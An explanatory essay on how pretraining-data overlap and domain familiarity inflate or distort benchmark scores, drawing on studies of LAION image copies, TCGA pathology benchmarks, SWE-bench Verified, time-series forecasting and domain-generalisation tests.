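Gao and colleagues' stain edit added only one point to CLIP's accuracy on Camelyon17, perhaps because CLIP's undisclosed training data already included similar slides. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model on data from three hospitals and tests it on a fifth has split their own data properly, but they did not choose the pretraining data and often can't inspect it. The fifth hospital's share of the pretraining data, $q_d^{\text{pre}}$, may be above zero even though its share of the fine-tuning data is zero. A strict test of domain generalisation needs both shares to be zero.

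Pretraining data can overlap with a test set in several ways.

| Overlap | Example | How to remove it from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The test photograph is also on a website that pretraining covered | Match files, or use data recorded after the model's release |
| Near copy | The website has a cropped version, or another picture from the same shoot | Search for very similar images |
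| Familiar domain | The website has other photographs from the same camera | Test on a domain absent from pretraining |

### Copies of test images in web data

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, looked for the test images of popular benchmarks in larger training collections, including LAION-400M, which has about 407 million captioned images from the web. They compared the images' CLIP vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. They counted a pair as an exact copy at 0.98 or above and as a near copy between 0.95 and 0.98. LAION-400M contained copies of 1.8% of the images in the Flickr30k benchmark and 10.7% of those in OpenImages.

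These cut-offs miss many altered copies. In a trial with deliberately rotated, cropped or recoloured images, the lower cut-off caught only 16%. But some of the "near copies" are separate photographs of the same person or object in a different pose.

Ramos and colleagues then tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Its overall accuracy was 54.18%.

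| Kind of copy in LAION | Images | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 271 | 60.15% | 54.15% |
| Near | 2,281 | 67.65% | 53.54% |

The 14-point gap for near copies is far too large to be chance, but memorisation may not explain all of it. Images that recur on the web, such as standard product photographs, may be easier, and the study did not match the two sets for difficulty. Exact copies should help a model that memorises at least as much as near copies do, yet their gap is less than half as large. With only 271 images, this is only weak evidence. Leaving out the near copies lowers the overall benchmark score by only 0.64 points.

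A copy of a test image in the training data can also lower accuracy. In ImageNet, 789 validation images have an exact copy in the training set, and 778 of those copies have a different label. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 29% of the 778 right, compared with 81% of the images without an exact copy. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't determine whether a score is too high or too low, or by how much.

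### Patients and hospitals in whole-slide benchmarks

Some pathology models answer written questions about an entire tissue slide. Most of their training data and many of their tests come from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), whose barcodes identify the hospital, patient and slide. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used these barcodes to compare eight training sets with four benchmarks. The table shows each model's published accuracy on one benchmark, SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and the share of that benchmark's patients who also appear in the model's training data.

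| Model | Patients also in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| SlideChat | 0% | 81.2% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 94.3% | 46.5% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | none detectable | 40.2% |
| WSI-VQA | 10.4% | 27.6% |

The two highest scores come from models with overlaps above 90%, and on a second benchmark the best model had trained on data from every test patient. But the model with the largest overlap in the table scored 46.5%, and SlideChat reached 81.2% with no overlap. The models differ in architecture and in the kind of data they trained on, so we can't tell from the table how much the overlap raised any score.

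To control for difficulty, Zhang and colleagues ran WSI-LLaVA themselves and compared its accuracy on patients inside and outside its training data, using the same benchmark. Accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 points higher for patients in the training data in all four reported subsets. But each subset contains only 14 to 58 examples from patients outside the training data. By the usual formula, the standard errors of these gaps are between 7 and 14 points, and every gap is smaller than its standard error. The subsets also share patients, so the four positive gaps are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. The audit proves that the models could have memorised, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation inflated their scores.

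It also found that the training and test sets of the WSI-VQA benchmark share no patients, but that every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides. The score therefore does not show how well a model performs on slides from new hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues suggest checking models with secret pretraining data by testing whether a simple classifier can identify which hospital a slide came from using the model's features. This seems unreliable, because staining can reveal the hospital even if the model was not pretrained on its slides. The audit covers only the stage in which models learn to answer questions, not the earlier pretraining of their image networks.

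### Programming tasks with public solutions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the original fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. The original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark.

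In the audit, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Separately, OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away.

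The two faults interact when a test requires a function or parameter name that the task description never mentions. A competent programmer would fail such a test, while a model that has memorised the project's later code can pass it. In one task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the required parameter. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

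OpenAI does not estimate how much contamination inflated SWE-bench Verified scores overall, and flawed tests also lower scores. It stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its contamination check found fewer and milder cases. Leading models' pass rates on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

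### Forecasts of data that did not yet exist

One way to rule out copies is to test on data that did not exist when the models were trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) does this for pretrained forecasting models, which learn from a large collection of time series and then forecast a new series without further training. According to the paper, all the pretrained models had been released by 1 January 2026, when every forecast starts.

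The study compares 13 forecasters. Four are classical statistical methods, three are models trained separately on each dataset, and six are pretrained: three from the Chronos family, two from the TimesFM family and one called Moirai. The seven groups of series come from five domains. The measure is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. For a forecast $\hat y$ of the next $h$ values after time $T$, with a season of $m$ steps, it is

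$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^{h}|y_{T+k}-\hat y_{T+k}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The denominator is the average error on past data of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower scores are better. The table gives the best average MASE for each kind of method.

| Group | Series | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained | Pretrained against classical |
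|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 | 25.8% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 | 28.4% lower |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 | 16.9% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 12.5% lower |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 12.6% lower |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 | 10.6% higher |
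| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 | no significant difference |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi pick the winner of each group by its average rank across the group's series, because one unusual series can distort an average error. By this measure, pretrained models won five groups. On electricity, the classical method Theta ranked first, although the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, there was no detectable difference between any of the methods, including the one that just repeats old values.

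Three of the five wins are on Wikipedia, so the pretrained models won in three of the five domains. The comparison with classical methods also overstates their advantage. Against the best non-pretrained method, it shrinks to 0.9% on air quality and 4.6% on weather, but is still between 11% and 21% on Wikipedia. The pretrained models were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values contained fewer on average, and only 71% for Moirai.

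Neither of the two series properties tested explained where pretraining helps. Daily Wikipedia page views had almost no regular seasonal pattern and showed the largest gains, while weather had the strongest pattern and a moderate gain. Exchange rates were as irregular as the page views but showed no gain.

The training data fit the pattern better. TimesFM's developers describe its pretraining data as mostly Wikipedia page views, around 100 billion data points up to late 2023. To check whether every pretrained model simply does well on Wikipedia, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against one another on each series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so a difference in difficulty alone can't easily explain the larger lead on Wikipedia.

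The effect is small. A randomly chosen Wikipedia series favours TimesFM more than a randomly chosen series from another domain in about 56% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The reported p-value is below 0.00001, but it is calculated as if the 1,500 Wikipedia series were independent, although they all come from one domain. The paper also doesn't establish that Chronos had no page views in its own training data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the result an association, and it is based on one start date and one corpus.

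A later test set does not remove the model's familiarity with a domain. Let $p_{d,t}$ be the distribution of data from domain $d$ in year $t$. A model whose pretraining data end in 2023 can't have memorised page view counts from 2026. But a page's traffic still jumps overnight when its subject dies or a film comes out, and if $p_{d,2026}$ is close to $p_{d,2023}$, whatever the model learned about such jumps still applies. Later data therefore test robustness to change over time. To test robustness to a new domain, developers need some $d'$ absent from pretraining, and they can find one only if the model's makers disclose which domains they used.

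### ImageNet pretraining in domain-generalisation tests

The standard tests of domain generalisation have had this problem for years, because their networks usually start from weights trained on labelled ImageNet images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the results depend on those weights. They trained all layers of one set of networks on the training domains. In another set they trained only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features, to measure how far each test domain is from ImageNet.

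| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ordinary photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Letting the network learn more from the training domains made it worse at recognising photographs, which it could already do from pretraining. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that the network can generalise from clip art to photographs. The training domains contributed a great deal to its performance on sketches.

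Yu and colleagues recommend either pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. They re-ran ten methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, and tested each model on several domains for the larger datasets. In the new ranking, RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr, a newer method, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which looks for flat minima, stayed first.

Their main evidence that label-free pretraining leaks less is that training only the last layer no longer gives the best results, but this could have another cause. One label-free method scored 7.5% on OfficeHome with only the last layer trained and 53.8% with the whole network trained, so its features were evidently useful, but a single layer couldn't exploit them. The pretraining images also still come from ImageNet, so pretraining still covers photographs.

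### Web-trained models and ImageNet-C

Even sketches may be familiar to a model trained on the web. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored how unusual each domain of the standard benchmarks looks compared with the others, and found that domains from the same benchmark cluster together. They take this clustering, along with CLIP's high accuracy without fine-tuning, as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy for web-trained models.

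The most direct test is to remove a domain from pretraining. According to Son and colleagues, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2024 by retraining CLIP on natural images alone, and its accuracy under distribution shift fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues instead tried to remove a domain from a CLIP model that was already trained. They trained it until its features for DomainNet, a benchmark of sketches, clip art and other styles, resembled its features for random noise, and used 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general ability. Compared with training on the captioned images alone, this lowered average accuracy by about nine points on DomainNet, but also by four points on 33 other datasets. Because the procedure also damaged the model more generally, its later failures are hard to interpret.

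ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs, has become a less useful test for the same reason. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION. ImageNet-C can still test whether a web-trained model copes with blur, but it can no longer test whether the model copes with a kind of damage absent from its training data.

The replacement benchmark uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One turns the picture into a mosaic of smaller pictures, another reduces it to bent vertical lines, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The new images are further from LAION (an FID of about 70) than those in ImageNet-C (about 40). Among nine models pretrained on LAION data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new benchmark and about 10 on older ones, so the new benchmark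 separates models better.

Li and colleagues also treat models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that the dataset is further from the training data. This is weak evidence, because a severe enough distortion destroys the information that any observer would need. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants. Some models can therefore handle very strange images, such as mosaics, but cameras in hospitals or forests rarely produce them.

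### When familiarity is an advantage

Familiarity with a domain can be useful. Someone who needs to forecast Wikipedia traffic should welcome a model that has learned from a decade of it, and the model's low error on 2026 data is a real result. Yu and colleagues accept this, and advise anyone who only wants the highest accuracy to use the strongest pretrained weights available.

Zhang and colleagues consider a similar objection, that TCGA samples cancer cases so broadly that a good score on it shows clinical competence. They reply that a new hospital has different scanners, stains and patients. This is convincing for such a hospital, but one whose slides closely resemble TCGA's may well get the accuracy measured on the benchmark, provided that the score doesn't come from memorised patients.

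The error lies in the claim. Suppose a model is right on 95% of new cases from familiar domains and 75% from unfamiliar ones. If a share $r$ of the cases in use is familiar, its accuracy is

$$0.95\,r+0.75\,(1-r)$$

which is 93% at $r=0.9$ and 79% at $r=0.2$. A test on familiar domains gives 95% in both situations. Copies are different, because they can distort the estimate even for familiar domains. A remembered bug fix is of little use for the next bug.

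Developers can seldom find out $r$ when the pretraining data are secret. They can still collect recent records at the clinic that will use the model, keep them unpublished, and test on patients who appear in no public archive. The score estimates accuracy at that clinic whether or not pretraining covered its domain. It doesn't estimate accuracy at other clinics, whose slides may not have appeared in any form in the model's training data.
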